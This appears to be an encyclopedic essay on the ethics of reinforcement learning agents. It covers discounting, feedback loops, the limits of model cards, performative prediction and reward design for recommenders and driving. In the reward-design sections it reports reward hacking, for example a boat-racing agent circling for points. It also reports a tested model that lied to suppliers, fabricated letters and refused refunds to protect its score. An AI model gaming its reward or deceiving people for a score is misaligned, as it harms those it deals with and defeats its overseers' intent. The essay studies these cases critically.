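# Ethical issues of reinforcement learning agents that act in the world

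## How a reinforcement learning agent learns and acts

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns, by trial and error, to choose actions that bring the most reward over time. The reward is a number that the system receives after each action, according to a rule its designer has chosen. Nobody tells the system which action is right, so it has to try actions and register what reward follows. In the *Introduction* chapter of their standard textbook, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto identify two distinguishing features of RL: trial-and-error search, and the fact that an action may affect the next situation and, through it, all later rewards.

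Both features matter ethically once the system acts on people. A program can learn chess by losing a million games against itself without harming anyone, but one that learns in the same way which videos to show, when to send a health message or what price to charge is experimenting on people, and it may change them. Much ethics guidance for machine learning is written with classifiers in mind, which label a fixed set of examples. Seeing where that guidance fits RL and where it does not requires understanding the parts of an RL system.

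### The parts of the problem

*Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022), a white paper on public policy for RL, explains the method with an imaginary video app. A video starts when the user opens the app. The user can swipe to skip it, and if they watch to the end, the next one plays automatically. The app must therefore repeatedly choose which video to play next.

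A designer could write the rule by hand, telling the app to play recent videos on whichever topic the user most often watches to the end. But the user may tire of that topic, and they would never see topics the app hasn't already shown them. With RL, the designer chooses only the general form of the rule and a reward, most obviously total watch time, and an algorithm searches for the rule that earns the most reward.

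The *agent* is the system that makes the choices. The *environment* is everything that those choices affect and that the agent receives observations from, here the user, the phone and the catalogue of videos. The boundary between them is partly a matter of convenience. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a later chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook, treats whatever the agent cannot change at will as part of the environment, including the calculation of its reward.

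In the video app, an *action* is playing a particular video. The *state* is the condition of the environment at that moment, including the user's mood and how many cooking videos they have just watched. An *observation* is the part of the state that reaches the agent, here a log of views, skips and times. The log shows that the user skipped a video after four seconds, but not that they did so because the doorbell rang. The *policy* is the learned rule that maps the agent's observations to its actions. Here it takes a viewing history and outputs the next video, or a probability for each candidate. The *reward function* assigns a number to each step, such as the seconds watched. The designer makes all these choices and also decides how far ahead the agent's reward counts. Together, these decisions make up the *specification*.

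### The objective and the Markov assumption

The agent's training aims at the highest expected sum of discounted rewards:

J(π) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ ]

Here π is the policy, and r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards after the first action, the second and so forth. The *horizon*, n, is the number of steps that count. The *discount factor*, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes each later step count for less. E is the expected value, the average over all the ways a session might go when π picks the videos, since users do not respond the same way every time. J(π) is a single score for ranking policies.

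The action an agent prefers can depend on γ. Suppose the app can play either a sensational clip that holds the user for 60 seconds, after which they close the app, or a calmer video that holds them for 40 seconds and leads to another 40 on the next video. If γ is 0, only the first reward counts, so the agent prefers the clip, 60 to 40. If γ is 0.9, the calmer video is worth 40 + 0.9 × 40 = 76 and the clip is still worth 60, so the agent prefers the calmer video. The preference switches at γ = 0.5, even though the user's behavior is the same.

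Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, interprets the discount factor γ as an assumption that the interaction will end at the next step with probability 1 − γ. Under this interpretation, the agent plans for roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is ten videos when γ is 0.9 and a hundred when it is 0.99. Discounting also serves a mathematical purpose by keeping the sum of rewards finite when the interaction has no natural end. Neither reason for discounting settles the moral question of whether a later harm should count for less.

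Most RL methods add an assumption about how the environment changes, named after the mathematician Andrey Markov:

P(sₜ₊₁ | s₁, a₁, …, sₜ, aₜ) = P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

P is a probability, the vertical bar means "given", sₜ is the state at step t, and aₜ is the action at that step. Someone who knows the present state and action cannot predict the next state any better by also knowing the earlier history. A problem that has this property is called a Markov decision process.

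*Finite Markov Decision Processes* treats the assumption as a requirement on the state, not on the world, so it can be met even for human beings, for whom it looks implausible. The state has to contain everything in the past that makes a difference to the future. If the designer of the video app records only the last video as the state, a user who has just seen one cooking video and a user who has just seen nine in a row are in the same state, though they will probably respond differently to another cooking video. The designer can fix this by making the whole viewing history the state. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) notes that using the whole history always restores the assumption, but the resulting state may be too large to use. Designers therefore leave some information out, and the policy cannot respond to anything they omit.

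The agent also needs *exploration*, which means taking actions that may be worse than the best one it knows in order to learn their effects. In the simplest method, the agent usually plays the video with the highest estimated watch time and occasionally plays a random one. In a more refined method, Thompson sampling, the agent plays each video with a probability equal to its chance of being the best choice, given the evidence so far. Without exploration, the app may never show a first astronomy video to a user who would love astronomy. The people who receive the trial videos may get worse videos as a result, usually without having agreed to a trial.

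### Classification as RL with one step

Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022) point out in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* that supervised learning, which trains models such as classifiers on examples with known answers, is a special case of RL in which the horizon is one step and the reward is accuracy.

For a classifier that sorts videos into "suitable for children" and "unsuitable", the video is the state, the label is the action, and the reward is 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one. There is only one step (n = 1), so the objective reduces to E[r₁], and the discount factor drops out because there are no later rewards. Since r₁ is either 1 or 0, its expected value equals the probability of a correct label, which is the classifier's accuracy.

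The classifier's actions also do not affect the next state, since labelling one video does not change which video arrives next. The classifier does not need to explore either, because the training set contains the correct label. The designer can use that label to work out the reward for every possible answer, including those the model did not give.

*Bandit* problems, named after the slot machine or "one-armed bandit", lie between classification and full RL. In a contextual bandit, the agent sees a context, picks an action and learns the reward of that action only. It therefore has to explore, as in full RL, but as in classification, its actions don't affect the next context. Murphy gives the example of online advertising, where the context is the web page, the action is the advertisement and the reward is a click.

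The video app could also use a bandit algorithm, which would choose each video separately, based only on how long the user is likely to watch it. Treating decisions as separate is reasonable in the adaptive experiments that Gazi and colleagues describe, because each decision usually concerns a different person, and it is fair to assume that treating one participant does not change the next. But when the same user returns to a video app every evening, the videos shown today may well change what that user will watch tomorrow. A bandit algorithm does not account for that change.

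### Three kinds of feedback

The white paper by Gilbert and colleagues distinguishes three loops through which an RL system and its surroundings affect each other.

In *control feedback*, the action depends on the latest observation. When a user skips two football videos, for example, the viewing history then includes those skips, and the policy maps this new history to a cooking video. The policy itself does not change. Similarly, a thermostat switches on the furnace when the temperature drops, without learning anything.

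*Behavioural feedback* changes the policy. Over thousands of sessions, users stay longer after a cooking video than after a football video, so the algorithm adjusts the policy to show cooking videos more often. The algorithm then learns again from the next batch of sessions, which the adjusted policy produces. Lambert, Snoswell and colleagues observe in *Designing societally beneficial reinforcement learning systems* (2022) that this makes the policy, the stored data and the environment so interdependent that the cause of a failure is hard to trace.

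*Exo-feedback* is a change in the wider domain in response to the deployed system, outside what the designer specified it to model. On a video app, for example, creators notice that outrage and conspiracy hold viewers, and they make more of both. The designer treated the catalogue as given, but the app has changed it. Richer observations and a longer horizon could in principle bring the creators' behaviour inside the model. In practice, as Gilbert and colleagues argue in their paper on Reward Reports, some of the domain always stays outside.

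These loops also occur outside RL, as the white paper notes. A company that retrains an ordinary classifier on fresh data every week will encounter both behavioural feedback and exo-feedback. Gilbert and colleagues claim that RL builds behavioural feedback into what the designer optimises, so some of the risk is present in the specification before anyone deploys the system. This claim is more modest, and easier to defend, than the claim that RL poses wholly new problems.

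### Live learning, past records and frozen policies

So far the video app has learned while people use it. This is *online* learning, in which the agent's own actions produce the data it learns from. In *offline* learning, the algorithm derives a policy from a fixed set of past records, such as last year's viewing logs, without trying anything new. This avoids experimenting on users, but the logs cover only the videos that the old policy played. If it never played astronomy videos to teenagers, the logs contain no direct evidence of how teenagers respond to astronomy. Gilbert and colleagues expected companies to begin with offline learning because it carries less risk, and warned that a policy learned this way is more exposed to a mismatch between the old data and the present world.

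Where a good simulator exists, developers can use it to avoid both difficulties. Gazi and colleagues cite an agent that beat champion human players of Gran Turismo, a realistic racing game. All its crashes during training happened in simulation, and its developers then deployed the policy as a fixed controller that learned nothing further.

A policy may or may not keep changing after deployment, regardless of where its training data came from. A frozen policy is one whose parameters stay fixed. In *The Societal Implications of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Whittlestone, Arulkumaran and Crosby (2021) give the example of a robot arm that learns to pick up one type of object at one place on a factory line. If its policy were frozen, the arm would most likely fail when the object or its position changed. For this reason, they expected the applications with the greatest impact to need some continued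 learning. Freezing a policy stops behavioural feedback, but a frozen policy that recommends videos still reacts to every swipe, and video creators still adapt to it.

In commercial use, training and deployment can overlap. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) describes a model that suggests edits to programmers as they type and handles over 400 million requests a day. The company behind it released new versions to users throughout the day, taking 1.5 to 2 hours to roll out each one and collect the data for the next training step. The model therefore keeps learning after deployment, although each version stays fixed until the next one replaces it.

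The post also gives a simplified reward, which shows how a designer's choice of values affects an agent's behavior. The reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If the user would accept with probability p, a suggestion has an expected reward of 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25, so the best policy shows a suggestion only when p exceeds 25%. This simplified objective covers a single step, which makes it a contextual bandit problem by the definitions above. The company nevertheless calls it RL, so a product's label is a poor guide to how far ahead its agent plans.

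### Where RL acts on people now

Recommendation is the application closest to the running example. *RecoMind* (2025) reports a trial on a video streaming platform with 40 million users, in which an RL policy increased the volume of videos watched by 8.85% and the number of watches lasting at least ten seconds by 15.81%, compared with a policy that looked only one step ahead. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes a system that ran on the short-video feed of the Chinese platform Kuaishou in late 2024 and raised average watch time by 0.131% and weekly retention by 0.021%. Kuaishou's gains are tiny per person, but the developers say they amount to millions of additional active users on a platform of that size. Both trials show that RL can increase viewing, but these figures do not measure whether the viewers were better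 off.

Gazi and colleagues review health apps that decide during the day whether to send a person a prompt. HeartSteps, which encourages physical activity, has been deployed four times, with groups that included sedentary adults, adults with high blood pressure and adults with obesity. The state might include the user's location and current activity, and the action is to send a walking suggestion or not. Each person provides little data, and someone who gets too many badly timed prompts may delete the app, so the agent can't explore much. In clinical trials, researchers often have to fix the learning algorithm in advance for the whole trial, even though the policy it produces keeps changing.

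The same survey lists autonomous driving, games and robotics as areas where RL has performed well. According to the survey, such successes depend on a great deal of practice, in the target environment or a faithful simulator, and on an environment whose workings change little. A race track is more stable in this respect than a public street, where other drivers and pedestrians may change their habits in response to the automated cars.

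In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, Rawat (2026) lists field uses of reinforcement learning that include marketplaces, pricing, revenue management, advertising bidding and inventory control. Rawat cautions that the methods are brittle, need large amounts of data and depend on accurate simulators. The survey also cites research on algorithmic collusion, in which separate pricing algorithms learn to keep prices above the competitive level. Customers then pay higher prices, even if no seller specified this behavior.

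Language-model assistants fit the formalism. The conversation so far is the state, the reply is the action, and the user's next message helps form the next state. A December 2025 version of Murphy's overview covers rewards learned from human feedback, rewards that a program can verify, and multi-turn training for models that act as agents.

Most of this training happens before release, but some now uses the responses of real users. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the makers of Cursor train Composer, an agent that edits code and runs commands. Developers usually train such agents in simulated coding environments, but the person directing the agent is much harder to simulate than the computer. The company therefore collects users' responses to the current version, converts them into rewards, adjusts the model, tests it for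 regressions and releases the result. Each cycle takes about five hours. In a comparison on live users, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. At that time the reward usually arrived within an hour of an edit, but the developers expected later agents to work unattended for longer, so that users would judge finished work instead of each step.

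## What ethics guidance for classifiers leaves out

The case for giving RL ethical guidance of its own rests on two premises and a conclusion:

1. The usual guidance for machine learning directs developers to look for ethical risk in a system's data and outputs, and to measure both at one time.
2. An RL agent's effects come largely from its specification, and its actions alter the data and the people it meets later.
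3. So an RL system can pass the usual tests and still do wrong.

Gilbert and colleagues argue that the main worry with a classifier is its output, such as whether its decisions are fair. With an automated vehicle that learns by RL, they argue, someone may have to define good traffic flow before the vehicle can learn good driving, and tests of the finished vehicle take that definition for granted. The conclusion is modest, since it requires only that tests could miss a bad definition, not that they often do. Whether the claim about classifiers is fair depends on what the existing guidance says.

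### What the guidance covers

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that developers release each trained model with a one- to two-page record. A model card has nine headings: model details, intended use, factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. Its core is a breakdown of the model's performance by group and by combinations of groups. The paper uses a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors to explain why combinations matter. The judges noted that the company hired many women and many Black people, but missed that the women were white secretaries and the Black workers were men in the factories, which left Black women with no chance of a job.

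Both worked examples are supervised models. One detects smiles in photographs of celebrities. When it labelled someone as smiling, it was wrong more often for older men than for other groups, and it missed a larger share of men's smiles than women's. The other scores online comments for toxicity. Its card compares the first version, which performed poorly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", with the fifth, which did better. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that developers should update the card with every release, so a well-kept card describes each version as it was at the time.

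The breakdown by group connects model cards to the standard measures of group fairness. One of these is the false negative rate, the share of true cases that the model misses:

FNR(a) = P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 1, A = a)

A classifier satisfies *equality of opportunity* when its true positive rate, the share of people with a correct label of yes for whom it answers yes, is the same for every group. *Equality of odds* also requires equal false positive rates, the share of people with a correct label of no for whom it answers yes.

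These measures need a correct label that does not depend on the model's answer. Whether a photograph shows a smile, for example, does not depend on the program's output. The video app has no such label for its choice of video, because how long a user watches tonight depends partly on what the app played last week. Its developer can still compare average watch time between groups, and Mitchell and colleagues suggest similar comparisons for systems that produce scores, such as pricing models. But average watch time can be equal across groups even when the app harms all of them.

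*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known proposal for data. It lists questions for a dataset's creator, from motivation through collection and use to maintenance. The creator explains how the sample was drawn, whether people knew about the collection and consented to it, whether they could later withdraw, and whether an ethics board reviewed the work. An early draft put legal and ethical questions in a separate section. Gebru and colleagues found that product teams tended to avoid answering them, so they moved the questions to the stages where they arise.

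Parts of a datasheet suit RL well. A full answer to the sampling question would state which videos the old policy played and with what probability, which anyone learning offline from its logs needs to know. The consent questions fit less well because they cover the collection and use of a person's data, whereas a user of the video app also receives the videos that the agent is trying out. Gebru and colleagues acknowledge that streaming data will need different questions, and suggest recording the number of examples per second instead of the total. An agent that learns online produces such a stream, but a count per second does not show that the agent influenced what entered it.

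The European guidelines are much broader. The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in 2019. They start from four principles (respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability) and derive seven requirements: human agency and oversight, technical robustness and safety, privacy and data governance, transparency, non-discrimination and fairness, societal and environmental well-being, and accountability. After a pilot with a survey and interviews, the group turned the guidelines into the *Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI)* (2020), a checklist that developers and deployers use to assess themselves.

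These guidelines count against the first premise as stated, because they cover much more than data and outputs and call for assessment throughout a system's life. For systems that keep learning, the checklist includes a question about whether the system might find unusual ways to score well on its objective. This is close to a question about *reward hacking*, which means earning high reward in a way that defeats the designer's purpose in choosing that reward. Still, none of the seven requirements is about choosing a reward or a horizon, and answering the checklist's questions does not give a developer a quantity to measure. The premise is sound in a narrower form, which is that the definite measurements the guidance offers developers are mostly of the data or the outputs of one version.

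### A model card for the video app

Suppose the video app's developer trains a policy to maximize total watch time, with a discount factor of 0.9, and fills in a model card honestly.

| Heading | Honest entry | What a reader would still not know |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Neural network trained by RL, version 12 | The discount factor, and which other rewards the developer considered |
| Intended use | Choosing the next video for users aged 13 and over | Whether watch time is a good stand-in for what users want from the app |
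| Factors | Age, sex, language, type of phone | How long each person has been using the app |
| Metrics | Average watch time, share of videos skipped | Anything the log omits, such as lost sleep |
| Training and evaluation data | Viewing logs from January and February | That earlier policies chose the videos in both logs |
| Quantitative analyses | Watch time within 2% across all groups | How each group's viewing has changed since the app launched |
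| Ethical considerations | Minors use the app | How creators are changing their videos in response |

A reviewer who checks this card for disparities between groups finds none. But the same check would miss a rise in conspiracy videos from 5% to 25% of viewing in every group over six months, because the card compares groups with one another and not with their own earlier viewing.

The discount factor, γ, is just as easy to miss. In the earlier example of the sensational clip and the calmer video, raising γ from 0.4 to 0.9 reversed the agent's preference. A developer might record γ with the other training parameters in the template's model details section, but few readers would recognise it there as an ethical choice.

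A conscientious developer could disclose the specification and its long-term effects on a model card. The template has a prompt for risks and harms, and Mitchell and colleagues describe their headings as incomplete and open to tailoring. They also admit that a card is only as reliable as the person who writes it. But the template has no prompt for the specification or its long-term effects, and a developer who has never thought about exo-feedback is unlikely to mention it under "caveats".

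### Where an RL agent's effects come from

In support of the second premise, Gilbert and colleagues identify four choices that designers make and pair each with a risk.

Choosing the horizon carries the risk of *inappropriate flow*, in which information moves between people in ways that break the norms under which they shared it. Gilbert and colleagues take this idea from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's work on privacy. A longer horizon needs more information, so a recommender that plans far enough ahead to keep creators on the platform must combine data about creators with data about viewers. The horizon also affects how an agent behaves. A vehicle with too short a horizon may learn to slam on its brakes just before each stop sign, and one with too long a horizon may crawl to save fuel for a junction miles ahead.

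Defining the reward carries the risk of reward hacking. For example, an agent that has to get through a maze, and receives more reward the closer it is to the exit, might learn to go round the outside of the maze instead of through it.

The third choice is what to leave out of the agent's observations and actions, which Gilbert and colleagues call pruning information. An automated car at a four-way stop might register only its distance from other vehicles and ignore pedestrians' eyes, drivers' hand signals and horns. This makes training far easier. But if a fleet of such cars dominated a city, the authorities might redesign the roads to suit the cars' sensors. Gilbert and colleagues call this *regulatory capture*, extending a term that normally describes an agency serving the industry it is supposed to regulate. They compare it to the history of jaywalking, in which pedestrians came to be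 seen as an obstacle to cars and largely gave up the streets to them.

Training several agents together raises the problem described by *Goodhart's law*, that a measure tends to fail as a means of control once others respond to it strategically. Agents that learn from one another can respond this way faster than any regulator can intervene. The white paper cites the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms reacted to each other's behaviour and caused a brief trillion-dollar market loss.

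The pairs are not clearly distinct. When the video app recommends a sensational clip because of a low discount factor, that is a horizon problem, but it could equally be classed as reward hacking. Most of the examples are also hypothetical, and several of the real ones are not clearly RL. Gilbert and colleagues illustrate pruning with Tesla's decision to rely on cameras alone, which they class as supervised learning, and they note that the big social media sites mostly ran static models at the time. The typology is more useful as a set of questions for designers than as evidence of how often RL goes wrong.

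Whittlestone and colleagues consider what the same premise means for society. They discuss six areas of concern: human oversight, safety, reward design, data collection, security and misuse, and work. Not all of these concerns are specific to RL. For example, if better robots replace fruit pickers, the effect on the pickers is much the same however the robots learned.

Ethics guidance for classifiers leaves out the pressure to collect more data. An agent that keeps learning needs a constant supply of fresh data, which gives companies a reason to infer more about their users and cities a reason to install more sensors. A datasheet describes only the data already gathered. The guidance also leaves out two security problems. Exploration keeps changing the data an agent trains on, so an attacker's interference is harder to tell from ordinary variation, and when rewards arrive late, a drop in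 performance takes longer to notice. A robustness test on a fixed dataset would not reproduce either problem.

### Retrained classifiers also change their populations

Critics can reply that none of this is peculiar to RL. Whittlestone and colleagues mention a system that, just by predicting a company's bankruptcy, causes the company's backers to leave and so makes the prediction come true. Juan Perdomo and three colleagues formalized the general problem in 2020 as *performative prediction*.

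Ordinary supervised learning assumes that examples come from a fixed distribution D and looks for the model parameters θ with the lowest average loss, where the loss ℓ measures how wrong the model is on an example Z. In performative prediction, the distribution depends on the model in use:

PR(θ) = E[ ℓ(Z; θ) ], with Z drawn from D(θ)

PR is the *performative risk*. The parameters now determine both the predictions and the population on which those predictions are evaluated.

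Suppose a model in the video app predicts the share of viewers who will finish a football video, and the app promotes football more heavily when the prediction is higher. If the prediction is θ, the true share is 0.3 + 0.5θ. A developer who starts with a prediction of 0.4 observes a share of 0.5 and retrains the model to predict that. With each further retraining, the share rises to 0.55, then 0.575, and approaches 0.6, where the prediction matches the outcome and retraining changes nothing. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model *performatively stable*. In a test on current data, its prediction would be exactly right, even though only 30% of viewers would have finished the video if the prediction had been zero.

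A retrained classifier can double an audience's interest in football and still pass its accuracy test, so the gap in the guidance extends beyond RL. When a company strategically deploys a series of classifiers, Gilbert and colleagues call this "human-driven RL".

A difference remains, and the same example shows it. Suppose the developer minimises the performative risk itself, with squared error as the loss. If a share p of viewers finish the video, the average squared error is p − 2pθ + θ². Substituting p = 0.3 + 0.5θ gives

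PR(θ) = 0.3 − 0.1θ

The risk is lowest at the highest possible prediction, θ = 1. The app then promotes football so heavily that 80% of viewers finish the video. The prediction of 100% is further from the actual share than the stable model's prediction was, but the average error falls from 0.24 to 0.20 because viewers now behave more alike and are easier to predict.

Retraining reached 0.6 by refitting the model each time the audience changed, and its calculation never counted the change in the audience as a gain. Minimising the performative risk does count it, and so does an RL agent with a horizon longer than one step, because its objective includes the rewards that follow from the changed state. Either can therefore score well by changing people. That is a reason to examine RL more closely, but it also suggests that guidance should apply to any system whose outputs shape its later inputs,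 whatever the developer calls the method.

### Broad principles and specific procedures

Another objection is that existing principles already cover RL. Beneficence, the duty to do good, applies to a recommender as much as to a surgeon. The European High-Level Expert Group on AI also listed RL as a form of machine learning in *A Definition of AI* (2018), which it wrote for use with its other work. The definition, as quoted in the University of Bergen's *What is artificial intelligence?*, also includes systems that adapt by analysing how their previous actions affected the environment.

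The complaint is right about values, since the argument requires no new moral principle and the harm in the video example is of a familiar kind. But the principle lacks a procedure. Gebru and colleagues describe how medicine acquired one. Doctors already had a duty to do good, but that duty did not prevent the gross mistreatment of people who had never consented, which spurred new standards. Before a drug trial in the United States, participants must now learn that the drug is experimental and must consent, and a review board and the Food and Drug Administration must examine the evidence of safety and the design of the trial.

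The video app's developer likewise cannot work out from the principle of beneficence whether a discount factor of 0.9 is acceptable, or that they should track each group's viewing over months. Whittlestone and colleagues similarly observed in 2021 that governance proposals tended to address "AI" in general, and they asked how notions of autonomy and safety would have to change for systems that act more independently.

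### Frozen and hybrid agents

Many deployed agents do not learn in use, which weakens the argument that guidance for classifiers is inadequate for them more than its proponents tend to admit. A frozen policy has a version number and a release date and does not experiment on its users, so a model card suits it fairly well. But the reward and horizon used in training still shaped the policy, and users and creators keep responding to it after release, so the model card still lacks a comparison over time.

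Freezing an agent's learning before release can also make problems harder to foresee. Whittlestone and colleagues point out that if developers can train agents almost entirely in private simulations, the public will see fewer warning signs before release. Some of those agents may do well in simulation but fail catastrophically outside it.

Hybrid systems combine a learned policy with human-written rules. When Google used RL to control cooling in its data centres, the system relied on two layers of verification against safety limits set by human operators. These limits make the agent safer, but they are also design choices, and a model card that covers only the learned policy might omit them.

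FactSheets, proposed by Arnold and colleagues in 2019, may suit hybrid agents better. A FactSheet is a supplier's declaration about a whole AI service, which may contain several models. *EvalCards* (2025) treats this breadth as a drawback for reporting the evaluation of a single general-purpose model. It is an advantage for a hybrid agent, because the people affected deal with the whole service.

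### Guidance from 2025 and 2026

Some newer guidance fits RL better. In February 2025 the European Commission issued guidance on which systems count as AI. According to a summary by the law firm Fox Rothschild, *The European Commission recently issued a formula for identifying Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025), the guidance describes RL as learning from a system's own experience through a reward function, and gives personalised recommendations in search engines as an example. It also distinguishes a system's objectives, which are internal, from its intended purpose, which is external. For the video app, the objective is watch time, and the purpose might be to entertain people or to inform them. The distinction is useful because a model card has a heading for intended use but none for the objective. However, the guidance uses it to help identify AI systems, and does not specify how far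 an objective may depart from the purpose.

Documentation has improved mainly in how tests are reported. *EvalCards* criticises model cards for focusing on traditional evaluation and having no dedicated structure for safety evaluations and risk assessments, which matter more for general-purpose models. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) puts a reporting system into operation. Its developers reviewed 52 papers and interviewed 10 stakeholders, then applied the system to 101,843 results from 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For each result, readers can see signals about reproducibility, completeness of documentation, provenance and risk, and whether the score is comparable with others.

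This makes it much easier to find out what a developer tested and what they left out. But for an agent in use, a benchmark result has the same limit as the video app's model card. It records behaviour on a set of test tasks, so it doesn't cover the audience's viewing habits six months later. Gilbert and colleagues' own proposal, the Reward Report, starts from the specification instead, and developers are meant to keep revising the report after deployment.

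## Choosing the reward

A designer's values enter the specification most directly through the reward. To write one, the designer must decide what to measure, whose interests to count, and how much of one good the agent may trade for another. Leaving something out of the reward is also a decision, because the agent then has no incentive to protect it.

A reward for driving has to reflect many considerations. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, list progress towards the destination, travel time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and the effects on everyone outside the car. Stakeholders range from passengers and manufacturers to cyclists and nearby residents, and the weight each deserves may differ by region. The designer has to turn all of this into a single number. Gilbert and colleagues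 conclude that specifying a reward often amounts to a public policy decision, and this holds even when an engineer makes the decision alone.

### The price of a crash

Suppose an agent that drives a car earns 1 for every kilometre and loses 1,000 for a crash. If the probability of a crash in any one kilometre is q, then

expected reward per kilometre = 1 − 1,000q

Suppose the agent earns 1 for each kilometre driven, loses 1,000 for a crash, and earns 0 for staying parked. It then prefers driving whenever q, the chance of a crash per kilometre, is below 1 in 1,000. For someone who travels 40 kilometres a day, that allows about one crash every 25 days. A designer who would tolerate only one crash per million kilometres has to set the penalty at 1,000,000. A designer who picks 1,000 because it looks large may be deciding how many crashes to accept without realizing it.

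The same reward, with 1 point per kilometre and a 1,000-point penalty for a crash, also affects smaller choices such as how fast to drive. Suppose the agent can cover 50 kilometres in an hour with a 0.1% chance of a crash, or 60 kilometres with a 0.5% chance. The slower hour is worth 50 − 1 = 49 points and the faster one 60 − 5 = 55, so the agent speeds up and makes a crash five times as likely. The passenger gets the extra ten kilometres, while pedestrians and other drivers share the added danger. The penalty is also the same for a dented bumper as for a death. To distinguish them, a designer needs two penalties, and must decide how many dented bumpers are as bad as one death.

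In theory, only the ratio between the reward per kilometre and the penalty for a crash matters. Raising them tenfold, to 10 and 10,000, makes every total ten times larger and leaves the best policy unchanged. In practice, Whittlestone and colleagues note that multiplying a reward by a constant can significantly alter the results of training, so two agents whose rewards express the same values may end up driving differently.

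### Four different failures

A reward can fail to capture what the designer wanted, or it can capture it perfectly but harm someone else. The first problem can come from a bad proxy, reward hacking or misleading shaping. People often confuse these problems, but they need different fixes.

A *proxy* is a measurable stand-in for what the designer wants. A driving agent's passengers want to reach their destination, but its reward is based on kilometres driven. With a crash risk of 1 in 10,000 per kilometre, each kilometre has an expected reward of 0.9. A direct trip of 10 kilometres therefore earns 9, while a 20-kilometre detour to the same address earns 18. The designer could find this fault by hand calculation before training the agent.

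Reward hacking, by contrast, is something a trained agent does. The driving agent might learn to collect its reward by circling a roundabout all day without delivering a passenger. Here the bad proxy made the hack possible, but a bad proxy and a hack can each occur without the other. An agent can't exploit the proxy if all its possible routes are the same length, and an agent with a well-chosen reward may still find a way to fool the sensor that records it. Knox and colleagues think the term unfairly blames the agent for correctly optimising a flawed reward.

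The best-known case of reward hacking comes from a boat-racing game in 2016. The designers rewarded points, assuming that an agent which collected points would win races. As Whittlestone and colleagues recount, the agent instead drove in circles, knocking over targets, and never finished. Such stories long circulated as anecdotes. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gathers 26 accounts of surprising behaviour, 16 of them newly recorded from the scientists involved. In one, an agent playing a video game sought out drug-induced hallucinations within the game to feign success. Because the collection is curated, it cannot show how common reward hacking is. The accounts also include valuable surprises produced by the same search for high reward, such as winning moves in Go that no expert had considered, so developers cannot simply train the inventiveness away.

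*Shaping* means adding extra reward to speed up learning. Designers are tempted to do this when the real reward arrives late, as when a car is rewarded only for reaching its destination. In the talk *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox shows how shaping can go wrong on a grid where an agent has to reach a goal square quickly. A reward of −1 per step expresses that aim exactly. A designer trying to speed up learning might instead give 1 for each step towards the goal and 0 for any other step. An agent four squares away then gets 4 by walking straight there. But it gets another 1 each time it steps back and then forward again, so it maximizes its reward by never reaching the goal.

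There is a safe way to give such hints. In *potential-based shaping*, the designer assigns every state s a score Φ(s), such as its closeness to the goal, and adds this to the real reward when the agent moves from s to s′:

extra reward = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

With no discounting (γ = 1), a step back subtracts as much reward as the step forward added, and a loop adds nothing overall. Knox warns that people often overlook the assumptions behind this guarantee.

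A reward can avoid all these faults and still be bad for people other than the agent's owner. If the driving agent belonged to a taxi company and its reward were exactly the company's profit, it might stop in cycle lanes to save time and avoid districts where fares are low. The company would see no error to correct, because the reward would match its own goal.

The start-up Andon Labs tested Google's Gemini 4 Argon model by having it run a simulated vending-machine business and scoring it by the final bank balance. According to the Russian-language news report *Новую ИИ-модель Google Gemini 4 Argon раскритиковали в первый же день* (2026), the model came third, and it lied to suppliers, fabricated confirmation letters and refused refunds for faulty goods. In its reasoning about one refund, it wrote that paying would lower the balance and therefore its score. The balance was a test score, not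 a training reward, and no real customer lost money. Still, the balance accurately measured the owner's takings, while the harm fell on the simulated customers and suppliers.

Whittlestone and colleagues see the same conflict in social media, where a company gains from engagement whether people enjoy what they see or are provoked by it. They expect even well-meant rewards to favour those who design or profit from them.

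### What published driving rewards allow

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on RL for driving and studied the rewards in ten of them in depth, mostly by corresponding with the authors. They had to ask because only one of the ten papers fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and the conditions that ended a drive.

The review applies eight checks to reward functions. Four cover definite faults: unsafe shaping, a ranking of trips in an order people would reject, too much tolerance of risk, and loopholes that an agent can learn. The other four cover warning signs: missing terms, terms that count the same outcome twice, tuning by trial and error, and an incomplete description of the problem.

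To check whether rewards rank trips as people would, Knox and colleagues compared a trip in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one in which it stays parked. Almost anyone would choose the parked car, but of the nine rewards that allowed the calculation, seven gave the crash the higher score. Knox's talk gives a simple example of how easily this happens. A car that earns 1 for each of four steps of progress and then loses 1 for crashing has a total of 3, while a parked car gets 0.

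A reward can rank the trips correctly and still accept far too much risk. Suppose arriving is worth 10, staying parked 0 and crashing −50. A policy that arrives 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time has an expected reward of 9 − 5 = 4, which beats staying parked. To find the break-even point, let p be the probability of arriving:

10p − 50(1 − p) = 0, so p = 5/6

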